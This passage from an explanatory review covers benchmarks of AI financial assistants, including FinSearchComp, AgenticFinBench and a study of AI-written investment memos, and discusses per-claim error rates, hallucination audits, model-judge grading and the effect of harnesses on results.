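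A formula passes its check if it points to the right input cells, even when one of those cells contains a wrong number. Suppose a workbook forecasts a company's revenue, starting from 100 today, and the agent has entered annual growth of 12% instead of the correct 10%. Every formula is correct, yet revenue after five years comes out at 176 instead of 161, about 9% too high. If the workbook values the company as a multiple of that revenue, the valuation is also about 9% too high. If debt equals half the correct valuation, the value left for shareholders comes out about 19% too high, because the debt stays the same.

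The scores by type of workbook fit this explanation. Fable 5.1 scored 87 on summaries of customer and company data, where a mistake mostly affects its own part of the sheet. It scored 70 on discounted cash flow models, which estimate what a company's future cash is worth today, and 70 on models of takeovers financed largely with debt. Both kinds of model are long chains of calculations, so an early error carries through to the end.

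Someone reviewing such a workbook would do better to spend the first half hour comparing the inputs with the source files than checking whether the formulas make sense, because the models' formulas usually do.

### Tests of finding the right data

Some wrong inputs come from the search for data. *FINSEARCHCOMP* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests this search with 635 questions of three kinds. Some require a current figure, such as IBM's latest closing price, and others a single historical figure, such as Starbucks' total assets on 27 September 2020. The hardest require a long series, for example to find the month between January 2010 and April 2025 in which the S&P 500 rose most. The answer is April 2020, with a rise of 12.68%, and the graders allow an error of 0.1 percentage points. An assistant that used the total-return index, which includes dividends, could name the right month but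 be marked wrong because its percentage fell outside that margin.

In August 2025 the team tested 21 models and products, and gave the questions to 50 financial experts with search tools. On the global questions, Grok 4 with web access scored 68.9% and the experts averaged 75%. On questions about Greater China, the best product, DouBao, was more than 34 points behind the experts. DouBao belongs to ByteDance, where most of the team works. These models are now more than a year old, so the gap may well have closed.

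The mistakes are more informative than the ranking. Some products searched the web when they had a more reliable specialised data tool. Others found the right source but took the opening price instead of the closing price, mixed currencies, or used old data. A few turned a simple request for a company's market value into a calculation with several steps.

Models did much better when the answer was in an annual report. According to the University of St. Gallen's *New Benchmark shows* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 91.6% of such questions correctly, compared with 82.8% for people. Doctoral student Jan Spörer built the test from 2,878 questions about 480 reports that weren't in the models' training data. Two-thirds of the errors occurred because the system failed to retrieve the relevant passage.

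Spörer and two colleagues then tried to improve retrieval with GraphRAG. In this method, a model extracts the main facts from a report, links them in a network and writes summaries of related groups of facts. The system then searches these instead of the full text. Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the rate of hallucinations, meaning invented information, rose by 6.1 points from about 3%. If both changes are measured from the original results, 93.7% of answers were correct and 9.3% contained something invented. These figures add up to 103%, so some answers counted as correct must also have included invented material.

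A model that reads one report well may still struggle to compare several. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about US filings. Accuracy fell by 14.35% when the questions moved from a single document to a comparison of companies, and by 18.60% when they followed one company over several years. The amount of text doesn't explain the larger drop on multi-year questions, because the company comparisons drew on more passages (5.6 on average, against 3.0). Companies change their terms, units and reporting segments over time, and a model can easily treat two figures as comparable when they aren't.

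### Grading by a jury of models

In Finance Agent v2, three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) decide whether an answer passes each check. All three are older and weaker than the top-ranked models, but this matters less than one might expect because checking whether an answer contains "86.2%" is much easier than finding the figure in a filing.

Hu and colleagues compared their own model judge with human graders on roughly 400 answers per set of questions, and the two agreed about 95% of the time. Agreement was lowest, around 92%, for live prices, which keep changing. But most of those answers are a single number. Deciding whether a comparison of three retailers' spending plans covers the right points leaves a judge more discretion, and Vals AI doesn't say how often its jury agrees with human experts.

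A majority vote of three judges can greatly reduce the effect of their individual mistakes, but it can't correct a flaw in the list of checks they all use. If each judge were wrong on 5% of checks, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong on less than 1%. But if a check on the list requires the answer that Centene owed no rebate, three careful judges will all mark down a defensible answer that differs.

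Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) warn that a judge nobody has tested against people may reward length, confidence or text that imitates the marking scheme. Their warning concerns written reasons for an investment, which have no known answer when the judge reads them. There is less room for such bias when the judge checks for one specific number. Jiang and colleagues also used three judges, but weighted their votes using an analysis of how well the judges were aligned.

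Some scores changed considerably when Vals AI replaced the judge in its Excel test. Meta's Wonder rose from 67.1% to 72.5%, while Gemini 4 Argon slipped from 75.2% to 74.8%. The judge determines only half of each score, and the template half depends on exact matches, so new runs of the models may explain part of the change. Whatever the cause, a gap of two or three points on a test like this isn't a good reason to choose one model over another.

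### From an average score to a single answer

A model's chance of being right depends on the task, so a model that scores 69.5% doesn't have a 69.5% chance on every question. At 81.8%, the best October score for general quantitative questions, someone who asked ten of them should expect about two answers to fail at least one check, and possibly more, because an answer that fails a check can still earn partial credit. If the questions asked for a financial model of a takeover, most answers would fail. Averaging scores over three runs also hides inconsistency. Galeone and colleagues found that the same agent can open the right filing in one run and the wrong one in the next.

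The tests are in some ways easier than daily work, because their designers remove ambiguity so that they can grade the answers. For version 1.1, Vals AI replaced many phrases such as "current year" and "last three quarters" with exact dates, and told the models to answer as if it were 7 April 2025. Hu and colleagues left out measures that institutions calculate in different ways, including some adjusted share prices. People who use assistants at work write "last three quarters" and ask for adjusted prices, so they run into problems that these tests exclude.

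The tools differ too. A bank's assistant may search a well-organised internal database, while Finance Agent has to search public filings. With the same model, the bank's assistant could therefore do better, or worse if the database uses number codes that the model can't interpret.

Vals AI doesn't report how its target analysts would do on the same questions. People were wrong on 17% to 25% of the questions in the other tests, so a 65% score here might be far below a junior analyst's or fairly close to it. A junior analyst, though, can usually explain where a number came from. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI and the financial AI company Rogo, argue that an answer is useful for a decision only if another analyst can audit how it was produced. They therefore award points for each step in their 928 tasks, including the choice of source, period and accounting definition.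 This catches answers that are right only because two mistakes cancelled out.

Finance Agent also scores a missing answer the same as a wrong one, so an assistant that reports it couldn't find a crucial figure gets zero, just like one that made the figure up. A user can spend a few more minutes searching for a missing figure, but may invest a client's money based on a made-up one. The St. Gallen test counts invented information separately, and that count may be more useful than the accuracy score to someone deciding how far to trust an assistant.

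## A test on real users' requests

Unlike Vals AI's questions, many requests people make of an assistant have no known answer. *AgenticFinBench*, which NashNova Research published in November 2026, tests assistants on 230 such requests from production logs, the records of a product in everyday use. One user asked whether AMD's forecasts tend to be cautious or optimistic, and another asked for an analysis of the toy maker Pop Mart. Two good analysts could answer either request differently.

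The team mostly kept the users' own wording, as in "What's chapter 2 of the intelligent investor saying???", but its filters removed many of the messy requests that come up in daily use. They cut the largest batch from 14,697 requests to 3,367 before sampling. The dropped requests included 1,110 that depended on an earlier conversation and 950 with relative dates, so the test doesn't cover questions like "and how did it do last month?"

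The team then ran the 230 requests through 18 systems, each pairing a model with a harness. The systems generated new answers, so the results don't measure the quality of the answers that the original users received.

### Marking an answer without a reference

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote a marking scheme for each request using only the request's text. One user asked how Nvidia's share price relates to its price-earnings ratio, and whether the price can rise if the ratio doesn't. It can, because the price equals the ratio times earnings per share, and earnings can grow. The scheme for that request lists 23 things a good answer contains, worth 100 points in total, and eight mistakes. An answer earns 5 points for the formula and another 5 for explaining that growing earnings can lift the price. It loses 80 points for the claim that the price can't rise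 without a higher ratio, and its score is then capped at 20.

This kind of scoring mostly rewards coverage, and an answer can cover every point with wrong figures, so the team added an audit. The same model splits each answer into its factual claims, leaving out forecasts and opinions, and the older DeepSeek V4 Flash checks each claim. Each confirmed error lowers the score by 3, 12 or 25 points, depending on how badly it damages the answer.

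In one case, an assistant called DuMate explained what the exchange-traded fund BITQ invests in and earned 92.5 points under the marking scheme. But it said the management fee paid for active stock selection, when according to the prospectus the fund passively tracks an index. It lost 12 points for that mistake, leaving a final quality score of 80.5.

### In the trace, or true

The auditor first checks whether the trace supports each claim. A calculation counts as support only if its inputs appear in the trace, and the model's own reasoning doesn't count. The auditor then decides whether the claim is true, searching for other sources if necessary. It can verify the claim, refute it, or leave it open, but it may refute a claim only with evidence about the same period. The two checks lead to four outcomes.

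| Outcome | Support in the trace? | True? | Example from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any verdict | Inflation averaged roughly 3% between 1915 and 1970 |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | Yes | The cost of capital includes lenders' interest and the return that equity investors demand |
| Unverified | No | Unsettled | Core property yields 5–5.5% when interest rates are high |
| Hallucinated | No | No | Pop Mart's shares were up 16.6% for the year |

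The first example is false. An agent answering a question about Benjamin Graham's *The Intelligent Investor* retrieved somebody's reading notes, which gave average inflation as 3%. The book gives the historical average as about 2.5% and uses 3% as an assumption about the future. The claim still counts as grounded because the agent accurately repeated what it found.

The same is true when a data feed is wrong. If a feed lists a share at 15.51 when it trades at 155.1, and the assistant repeats 15.51, the trace supports the claim. It makes sense to separate these errors from hallucinations, because the firm has to fix the feed in one case and the model or harness in the other, but both mislead the investor equally. The hallucination rate leaves out errors from wrong data, so it isn't an error rate, although the quality score does penalize the confirmed ones.

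The counts for all 18 systems add up to 231 grounded claims that the auditor refuted and roughly 1,270 hallucinated ones. For Gemini 4 Argon, nearly half of the false claims found were grounded. The real number of false grounded claims is probably higher, because the auditor may use the trace as evidence of truth and searches elsewhere only if that evidence is missing, insufficient or contradictory. A wrong price from a normally reliable feed could pass both checks.

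Missing support is often a poor sign that a claim is false. With GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, about 16% of claims had no support in the trace, but only 0.2% of the unsupported claims the auditor could settle were false. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Pi, a publicly available harness, only 3.5% of claims lacked support, but 29.5% of those the auditor could settle were false. A "no source found" warning would therefore help users catch false claims in the second product, but would rarely do so in the first.

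### The Pop Mart answer

The false claim about Pop Mart came from Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, running with a set of finance tools. It had retrieved a JPMorgan report according to which the share was down 18% for the year at HK$153.7 on 20 August 2026. It had also retrieved the closing price on 21 September, HK$155.1. These are enough to work out the return for the year so far:

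- Price at the start of the year: 153.7 / (1 − 0.18) = HK$187.4
- Return to 21 September: 155.1 / 187.4 − 1 = about −17%

Kimi's answer put the share about 55% below its August 2025 peak of HK$337 "but +16.6% YTD" (year to date). That gain would be right only if the share had started the year at about HK$133. The 16.6% figure is roughly the right size but has the wrong sign, so the model may have dropped a minus sign, although the audit doesn't establish the cause.

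The first half of the sentence is accurate to within about a point, which makes the second half easier to believe. The whole sentence describes a share that crashed and has begun to recover, when it had actually fallen further. An investor looking for a rebound might buy the share as a result.

The model had the right information and contradicted it, whereas people usually think of a hallucination as something a model makes up because it lacks information. A software check like the one Bloomberg describes, which compares numbers with their sources, should catch this error because nothing in the trace supports +16.6%, but it would pass the 3% inflation figure. A human reviewer would need patience to find the Pop Mart error, which was the 111th factual claim in the answer.

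### Quality and false claims

The 18 systems' average quality scores ranged from 65.42 to 89.20, and the share of their answers containing at least one hallucinated claim ranged from 0.9% to 47.0%. The two measures are only loosely related, as this selection shows.

| Model and harness | Quality score | Answers with a hallucinated claim | Grounded claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 89.20 | 3.0% | 80% |
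| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex CLI | 88.79 | 13.0% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 87.84 | 41.7% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 87.27 | 0.9% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Pi | 84.92 | 10.9% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, DSH | 80.68 | 21.7% | 44% |
| Seed-2.1-pro, Trae Work | 77.95 | 47.0% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, WorkBuddy | 71.27 | 27.4% | 93% |
| DuMate, DuMate CLI | 65.42 | 41.7% | 12% |

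The top three systems are within 0.6 points of each other, too close to rank confidently. Price is also a poor guide to performance, since the most expensive system, at about 91 cents per answer, came twelfth.

The 47.0% figure is uncertain because the team had only partial traces for Seed-2.1-pro and DuMate. If either system repeated a wrong figure from a data feed and the record of that feed was missing, the auditor would have classed the inherited error as a hallucination. Some claims may therefore be mislabeled, though they were still false.

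DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Pi is a better example of a high rate, because its trace supports 97% of its claims. Only 0.62% of its claims were hallucinated, but its answers averaged 127 claims each, so 41.7% of them contained at least one hallucinated claim. The system ranked first under the marking scheme alone, but fell to fourth after the audit deducted 7.58 points. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI lost 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first.

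To test whether the audit improved the ranking, the team showed financial experts pairs of answers that the scheme and the audited score ranked in opposite orders. The experts were not told which systems had written the answers. They agreed with the audited score on 66.1% of the pairs and with the scheme alone on 19.9%.

Hallucinated or unverified claims were also unevenly spread. Depending on the system, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for 38% to 93% of them. Reviewers would save a lot of time if they could tell in advance which answers those were.

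### One model in several harnesses

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 88.79 in Codex CLI but 71.27 in WorkBuddy, even though WorkBuddy came with built-in finance skills. That 17.52-point gap is bigger than the one between the first-placed system and the sixteenth. In WorkBuddy, the model scored 95.72 on the simplest requests and 60.70 on the hardest.

This is an extreme case, however. In its other three harnesses, the same model stayed within three points. GPT-5.6 Sol varied by about five points across three harnesses, and Claude Opus 5.5 by about four across four. In a full comparison of three models in three harnesses (without WorkBuddy), the choice of harness explained 2.4% of the variation in quality and the choice of model explained 3.7%. Most of the variation had other sources, such as a system doing well on one request and badly on the next.

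The harness matters much more for whether a reader can check the answer. In the same comparison, it explained 28.6% of the variation in how many claims were true but had no support in the trace, while the model explained 8.8%. The clearest case is Claude Opus 5.5, which had 86% of its claims grounded in Pi but only 44% in a harness called DSH. Almost all the unsupported claims that the auditor could settle were true, so users of the DSH version would mostly get correct statements but would have to find the evidence for more than half of them themselves.

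"Harness" here includes the instructions, the tools and some of the settings, and the test can't show which of these made the difference. Access to data may have contributed. The grounded share was 26.3 percentage points higher in answers with recorded use of financial data, after adjustment for the system and the type of request. Among answers for which the system had retrieved any evidence, the difference was only 8.3 points, so much of the benefit may come from looking anything up at all.

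### From simple retrieval to investment decisions

The team sorted the requests into four levels. Requests at the lowest level require a single fact, such as whether the Nasdaq 100 and QQQ are two different funds. Requests at the highest level require a judgement that depends on choosing a method, such as a discounted cash flow valuation of the Chinese food company Haitian. Average quality fell with each level, from 89.44 to 86.68, 82.63 and 79.18. The share of answers with a hallucinated claim rose from 12.2% at the lowest level to 19.6% at the highest.

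Only ten requests are at the lowest level, so its average isn't very reliable, and GPT-6 Luna did worse there than on the hardest requests. But the 7.5-point fall between the second level, which has 70 requests, and the fourth, which has 64, is harder to attribute to chance. The marking schemes also differ, so some of the decline could reflect stricter schemes for open-ended work.

Systems relied more on memory for easy requests. At the two lower difficulty levels, about 36% of claims were true but had no support in the trace, compared with 13% at the highest level. Answering from memory is reasonable for basic questions, such as what a fund is.

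The systems failed 22.4% of the reasoning points in the marking schemes. Almost half of these failures were in explaining how an event affects a company's profits or share price, partly because the schemes ask for such explanations so often. Their failure rate was 24.1%, only a little above average, while quantitative modelling had the highest rate, 27.6%. Many of the failures were omissions, so an answer that fails a point may still contain nothing false, as when it leaves out how interest rates affect a bank's margin.

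### Can DeepSeek mark its own work?

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the marking schemes, extracted the claims and graded the answers. It is also the model inside four of the 18 systems. A judge might favour answers that resemble its own, so the team had MiMo-V2.6, from a model family not among those tested, regrade the answers to 100 of the requests. The estimated favouritism was 0.11 points, with a plausible range from −0.87 to 0.63. This is too small to matter except between the most closely ranked systems.

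However, MiMo applied marking schemes that DeepSeek had written, and it didn't repeat the claim audit. So the check can't rule out that the schemes favour the kind of answer DeepSeek tends to give, or that the auditor was lenient on DeepSeek's claims. Such leniency seems unlikely to be a serious problem, because the system that lost the most points in the audit runs on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Human experts also checked samples of the auditor's work. They agreed with it 92.3% of the time on whether the trace supported a claim and 91.6% of the time on whether a claim was true, and they agreed with each other about as often. On individual points in the marking schemes, agreement was between 85% and 87%. These are good figures for a judge of open-ended work. But only about one in 180 claims is hallucinated, and hallucinations are a small minority even of the unsupported claims that the experts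 reviewed for truth. An auditor could therefore match the experts on 92% of claims and still be wrong fairly often when it rejects one. The team has each rejection checked again before any points are deducted.

The logs also have gaps. Claude Opus 5.5 in Codex CLI has no recorded tool call for 56.5% of its answers, yet only 8.3% contain no grounded claims. A claim normally needs a tool result to be grounded, so the count probably missed some calls.

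Of the 230 requests, 189 are in Chinese. In 17 of the 18 systems, true but unsupported claims were more common on the Chinese requests. For Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's own harness, the shares were 30.2% in Chinese and 8.2% in English. The team picked most of the English requests by hand and sampled the Chinese ones, so language may not be the cause. Still, a bank whose staff work in English may see different rates, and a different system may come first. NashNova doesn't name the product whose users made the requests, so it's hard to say how much these requests resemble those of other users.

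### Answers that users rated badly

Gulati, Singhania and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Intelligence in Large Language Models*, also drew on a product in everyday use, but they collected answers. Their benchmark, AFIB, came out in March with 432 answers that users of a financial assistant had rated badly. Few companies let anyone see their failures, so these answers could have been very useful, but the paper doesn't break down what was wrong with them.

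Its results come from separate test questions about Indian shares, which number "95+" in the abstract and 71 in the introduction. The five systems tested were GPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude, all listed without version numbers, and SuperInvesting, a specialised product. SuperInvesting ranked first in four of the five parts and scored 8.96 out of 10 for accuracy.

The authors appear to have an interest in SuperInvesting, the winner. The paper's subtitle names it. The team also had access to users' private ratings of a financial assistant, and SuperInvesting is the only one of the five systems that is a financial assistant. All the authors belong to The Future University, whose *Welcome to Investing using AI Bootcamp* describes a course with aims that include a portfolio with "100x growth potential in the next decade". This doesn't prove that they own SuperInvesting or earn money from it,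 but the paper has no statement of interests and doesn't say who does.

The measurements also have problems. Gulati and colleagues count any figure they can't verify as a hallucination, which merges two outcomes that *AgenticFinBench* keeps apart. They define consistency as one minus the variance of repeated answers, so the score depends on the units. If a system answers 88% and then 90%, its consistency is zero when the answers are written as 88 and 90 (a variance of 1), but 0.9999 when they are written as 0.88 and 0.90.

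In one example, they asked what share of EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation) the Indian conglomerate Reliance gets from oil and chemicals, its telecoms business Jio, and retail. GPT answered 43%, 28% and 29%, and concluded that these three businesses produced all of the EBITDA. Gemini answered about 43%, 32% and 13%, which leaves about 12% for the rest of the group. A user who didn't already know the correct figures would have little reason to rate GPT's answer badly, since its percentages add up to exactly 100.

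## How often a generated investment memo contains an error

An investment memo summarises a company's latest results for someone deciding whether to own its shares. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Gong, Luo and colleagues (2026), from Columbia University and New York University, checked memos written by an AI agent against official documents. The documents contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims, but because a memo contains dozens of claims, about four in ten memos had at least one that was contradicted.

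### 1,440 memos from four agents

The team chose 30 large American companies, three from each of ten industries, and 12 quarters for each company. For every company and quarter, four agents received the same official documents, such as the 10-K or 10-Q and the earnings release, and each wrote a memo, for a total of 360 memos per agent. The agents were Codex running GPT-5.5, Claude running Sonnet 4.6, one running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and one running qwen3.8-flash. Stronger models have come out since.

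The agents could use only the bundle, not web searches or anything they remembered from training. Each memo had to be 900 to 1,200 words and have the same seven sections, including a table of key figures. It could not include valuations, ratings or price targets. If the bundle lacked a piece of information, the agent had to write that it was not disclosed.

These rules make the task easier than most of those in earlier tests, because the agent doesn't have to find the right filing or build a financial model. Building one is where the AI models in Vals AI's test did worst. But the agent still had to condense an average bundle of about 294,000 tokens (fragments of words) into roughly 1,300. A memo cost about $1.50 with GPT-5.5 and 4 cents with the Qwen model.

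Commercial agents already do similar work. Anthropic publishes a sample agent called Earnings Reviewer, which turns filings and earnings calls into a draft note. According to Gong and colleagues, the agent has no systematic way to check each claim against the sources and relies on the person who signs off the note.

### How the team checked each claim

Software first split the memos into 77,272 claims, about 54 per memo, and sorted them by the kind of check they needed, such as looking up a quarterly figure or recalculating a growth rate. One memo gave Apple's sales as $102.5 billion, up 7.9% from $94.9 billion. Those rounded figures give 8.0%, so a checker that didn't allow for rounding would reject a correct claim. If a memo says why sales rose, the checker needs a passage where the company gives that reason.

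The checker then looked for evidence in the bundle the agent had used. Before comparing two numbers, it had to confirm that they had the same period, unit and accounting basis. American companies report under standard rules called GAAP, and many also publish "adjusted" figures that leave out certain costs. Home Depot's *Form 8-K* (2025), for example, lists earnings of $3.02 per share under GAAP for the last quarter of fiscal 2024, and $3.13 on an adjusted basis. Both are correct, so the adjusted figure doesn't refute a memo that gives the GAAP one.

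Each claim received one of five labels. Gong and colleagues reprint Codex's memo on that Home Depot quarter with the label for each of its 47 claims.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the Home Depot memo | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The evidence matches | Operating income was $4.5 billion, up 8.5% | 14 |
| Partially verified | Some figures match, or the evidence is inconclusive | Customer transactions were 400.4 million, up 7.6% | 11 |
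| Unverified | The checker found no matching evidence | The average ticket (spending per transaction) was $89.11 | 4 |
| Refuted | The evidence contradicts the claim | Comparable sales growth was not disclosed | 7 |
| Not applicable | There is no fact to check | The investment view is "constructive" | 11 |

The checker followed fixed rules that made it cautious about refuting claims. For customer transactions, it retrieved a number that didn't match the memo's, but it didn't refute the claim because the evidence was too ambiguous.

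### From 2% of claims to 40% of memos

The checker refuted between 1.17% and 1.77% of claims, depending on the agent, but between 36.94% and 41.11% of memos contained at least one refuted claim. Someone who reads one memo on each of the 30 companies can expect to find a refuted claim in 11 or 12 of them. *AgenticFinBench* found a similar gap between the rates for claims and for whole answers, with hallucinations in 0.03% to 2.38% of claims but in up to 47.0% of answers.

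Most of the gap is simple arithmetic. Suppose each claim has the same probability p of being refuted, regardless of the other claims in the memo. The probability that one claim survives is 1 − p, and the probability that all n claims survive is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Therefore:

- Probability of at least one refuted claim = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each claim has a 1% chance of being refuted, independently of the others, a memo with 50 claims has a 39% chance of containing at least one refuted claim. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a refutation rate of about one claim in a thousand.

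Codex averaged 63.2 claims per memo, and 1.77% of its claims were refuted. The formula therefore predicts that 1 − 0.9823^63.2, or about 68%, of its memos would contain a refuted claim, but the actual share was 36.94%. For Claude, which averaged 49.8 claims per memo, the formula predicts about 47%, and the actual share was 40.56%. The formula explains why the rate for memos is much higher than the rate for claims, but it overestimates the rate for memos, slightly for Claude and by a lot for Codex.

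### Why Codex's errors cluster

The formula overestimates how many memos contain an error because errors in the same memo aren't independent. Codex's memos contained about 402 refuted claims, or 1.12 per memo, but these were concentrated in 133 memos, with an average of 3.02 each. If the claims had been scattered at random, about 243 memos would have contained at least one, with an average of 1.65 each. Claude's flawed memos averaged only about one and a half refuted claims.

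One reason is that the same figure can appear in the summary, the table and the conclusion, so one mistake can produce three refuted claims. Codex's Home Depot memo repeats the claim about comparable sales in three sections.

Another reason is that Codex often wrote "not disclosed" for figures the company had disclosed. It did this in 132 claims, about a third of its refuted claims. The instructions sensibly told agents to write "not disclosed" instead of guessing, but an agent that overlooks a figure will then wrongly report that the company didn't disclose it. The table in the Home Depot memo has a row for each expected measure, and several rows are marked "not disclosed" in every column. An agent that misses one part of a document can get several rows wrong at once.

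Clustering also changes which agent looks best. Of the four agents, Codex had the highest share of refuted claims but the lowest share of flawed memos. The share of flawed memos seems more useful to someone who will rely on a single memo. The number of refuted claims is a better guide to how much correction a whole batch will need, although repeated mistakes inflate it.

A mistake repeated across several claims is somewhat easier to find. If a reviewer checks ten of a memo's 63 claims at random, the chance of picking at least one refuted claim is 16% when there is one and 41% when there are three. But a reader who doesn't check the sources may find a repeated mistake more convincing, because the summary, table and conclusion all agree.

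### What the Home Depot memo left out

According to the memo, Home Depot's sales rose 14.1% to $39.7 billion, which is correct. But the quarter had 14 weeks, compared with 13 a year earlier, and Home Depot estimates that the extra week added about $2.5 billion, half of the $4.9 billion increase. The company had also bought another business, SRS, in June 2024. Comparable sales, a like-for-like measure, rose only 0.8%.

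Codex wrote that comparable sales matter because they separate the retailer's underlying growth from the effects of the calendar and acquisitions. It then said the figure was not disclosed, but it is in the first paragraph of the earnings release. The memo also never mentions the extra week. This is a serious error, even though every sales figure in the summary is right, because an investor could easily conclude that Home Depot was growing at 14% a year when the underlying rate was below 1%.

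### Time, unit, context and concept

Gong and colleagues group the errors they reviewed into four patterns: time, unit, context and concept. Home Depot's figures show how each can arise.

An error of time is the use of a number from the wrong period. Under the heading "Latest Quarter Performance", Codex gave sales of building materials as $52.8 billion, which is more than the whole company sold that quarter. That figure and the ones for decor and hardlines add up to $153.2 billion, close to the company's full-year sales of $159.5 billion, so all three are clearly annual figures.

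An agent can get units wrong by misreading a table heading. Home Depot's release lists net sales as 39,704, in millions of dollars, and an agent that took the unit to be thousands would report $39.7 million instead of $39.7 billion. An agent can also confuse percentages with percentage points. Home Depot's operating margin, the share of sales left after operating costs, fell from 11.9% to 11.3%. That is a fall of 0.6 percentage points, or about 5%, so a memo that said the margin fell 0.6% would be wrong.

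Context gets lost when an agent reports a number without a condition that applies to it. Comparable sales rose 1.3% in the United States, so an agent that left out "in the U.S." would overstate the whole company's growth. An error of concept confuses one measure with another that has a similar name. If Codex had given 14.1% as the growth in comparable sales, for instance, it would have reported a real figure from the right quarter, but for a different measure.

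A memo can also contradict itself. Codex wrote that decor sales were down 0.3%, then wrote in the next sentence that no listed driver had declined. Experts who reviewed models' financial texts for *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found broken logic, along with misused terms and factual errors. A checker that compares one claim at a time with a filing may well miss such contradictions. One such checker labelled Codex's second sentence "partially verified".

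Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, describe a report by an older research agent that contains two different growth rates for the same company. The text has revenue growing 8% a year from 2022 to 2029, but the table has it rising from $128.7 billion to $250 billion, which is 9.9% a year. Haque and colleagues, who work at JPMorganChase, suspect that such agents research each section separately and don't check that the results agree. Either rate might be defensible, but a reader can't tell which one the valuation used.

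### Mistakes by the checker

The count of seven refuted claims in the Home Depot memo looks less reliable when compared with the earnings release. Three of the claims repeat the false statement about comparable sales. Two give sales per square foot as $556.90, which matches the release's figure for that quarter. The checker probably compared it with the full-year figure, $599.92. When the same number appeared in the memo's table, the checker labeled it "partially verified".

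The other two refuted claims are Codex's statements that sales inside and outside the United States were not disclosed. The release gives no quarterly dollar figure for either, so Codex could be right about the quarter if the checker relied on full-year figures from the annual report.

The checker also missed errors. It labelled the three annual product-line figures "partially verified" and verified an operating cash flow of $19.8 billion, a full-year amount in a table that otherwise covers the quarter. It found no evidence for the average ticket of $89.11, although that figure is in the release.

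The refuted label seems to be unusually unreliable in this memo. Human reviewers checked 200 refuted claims from the study and agreed with the label for 94% of them. Even if 6% of all Claude's refutations were wrong, and each involved the only refuted claim in its memo, the share of flawed memos would fall only from about 41% to 37%.

Errors the checker misses could matter more. Gong and colleagues also planned to audit claims labelled "verified", but the first version of their paper has blank placeholders where the results should be, so nobody outside the team can tell how many of those claims are false. Claims labelled "unverified" may or may not be errors. For example, the team warns that a memo may mention events from after the quarter, which the agent could know about only from its training, and that the checker may leave such claims unverified.

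People who read the claims themselves may find more errors. For *AnalysisBank* (2026), human annotators checked 564 claims from generated financial reports against their sources. The sources contradicted between 4.7% and 15.3% of the claims, depending on the system and model. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 1% to 2% figure, because the reports and models were different and the highest rate came from a small model, Qwen3-8B. But they suggest that 1% to 2% may be an undercount.

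The 1.77% for Codex also appears to be a share of all its claims, including those with no fact to check, which made up 11 of the 47 claims in the Home Depot memo. The rate among checkable claims would be higher.

The share of flawed memos doesn't reflect how serious the errors are. A memo counts as flawed whether it obscures the fact that sales barely grew or its only refuted claim is a slightly wrong ratio that no investor would notice. The finding that four in ten memos contain an error therefore doesn't mean that four in ten would mislead an investor. Gong and colleagues suggest weighting errors by how much they matter, but they haven't yet done so.

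### Do people make fewer errors?

The study didn't ask human analysts to write memos from the same documents, so there is no directly comparable error rate for people. As a rough comparison, Haque and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check claims in professional reports from two research firms against web sources. GPT-5.2 classified 4.72% of one firm's claims and 2.32% of the other's as errors.

Both rates are higher than those for the AI memos, but the comparison isn't fair to the professionals. The model searched the whole web instead of a fixed bundle, and it flagged differences of more than 1%. When Haque and colleagues looked at some of the flagged claims, most turned out to involve rounding or conflicting evidence. For example, the price Johnson & Johnson paid for Momenta Pharmaceuticals was $6 billion in one report but $6.5 billion in the announcement.

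Professionals also make mistakes in more complicated work. Green, Hand and Zhang (2016), in *Errors and questionable judgments in analysts’ DCF models*, examined 120 discounted cash flow models from American brokers' reports. They estimated that the typical model contained three errors of theory or execution, and that correcting a major error changed the average valuation by between −2% and 14%. Such errors could matter far more than a wrong ratio in a memo, though the AI agents' task was easier because it didn't involve valuation.

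When AI agents have to find their own sources, their claims are much harder to support. Haque and colleagues tested four research agents from 2025, and between 10.8% and 45.7% of their claims weren't in the sources they cited. An unsupported claim can still be true. One agent correctly gave the value of Synopsys's takeover of Ansys as about $35 billion, but linked to a page that had never existed.

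*K-FinHallu* (2026) reports a review of 2,265 answers from a financial question-answering service in everyday use. Human assessors flagged 960 of the answers for errors of any kind. Experts then examined 434 of those and confirmed that 224 contained hallucinations. If the other flagged answers were similar, about 22% of all the answers contained a hallucination. A low error rate per claim is therefore not enough to make an output reliable, even when the output is a single answer rather than a full memo.

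### Correcting a memo before anyone reads it

Gong and colleagues propose running the checker while the agent is still writing, but they haven't tested this. The agent would receive each refuted or unverified claim with the evidence, revise the claim and submit it for another check. After a set number of attempts, any remaining problems would go to a person.

Rewriting contradicted claims can introduce new errors. In *FinGround* (2026), 4.1% of revised answers contained a new error when a model rewrote one claim, 7.9% when it rewrote two, and 14.3% when it rewrote three or more. The same formula as before, with p = 4.1%, predicts 8.0% for two claims and 11.8% for three. The samples are too small to establish the exact increase, but Codex's flawed memos averaged three refuted claims, so they would be among the riskier ones to rewrite.

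The loop would also depend on the checker being right. For Home Depot's sales per square foot, the checker would flag the correct figure, $556.90, as wrong and might supply the full-year figure as evidence. Codex could then replace the correct number with an incorrect one, which the checker would verify.

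## How summarising a filing changes the investment verdict

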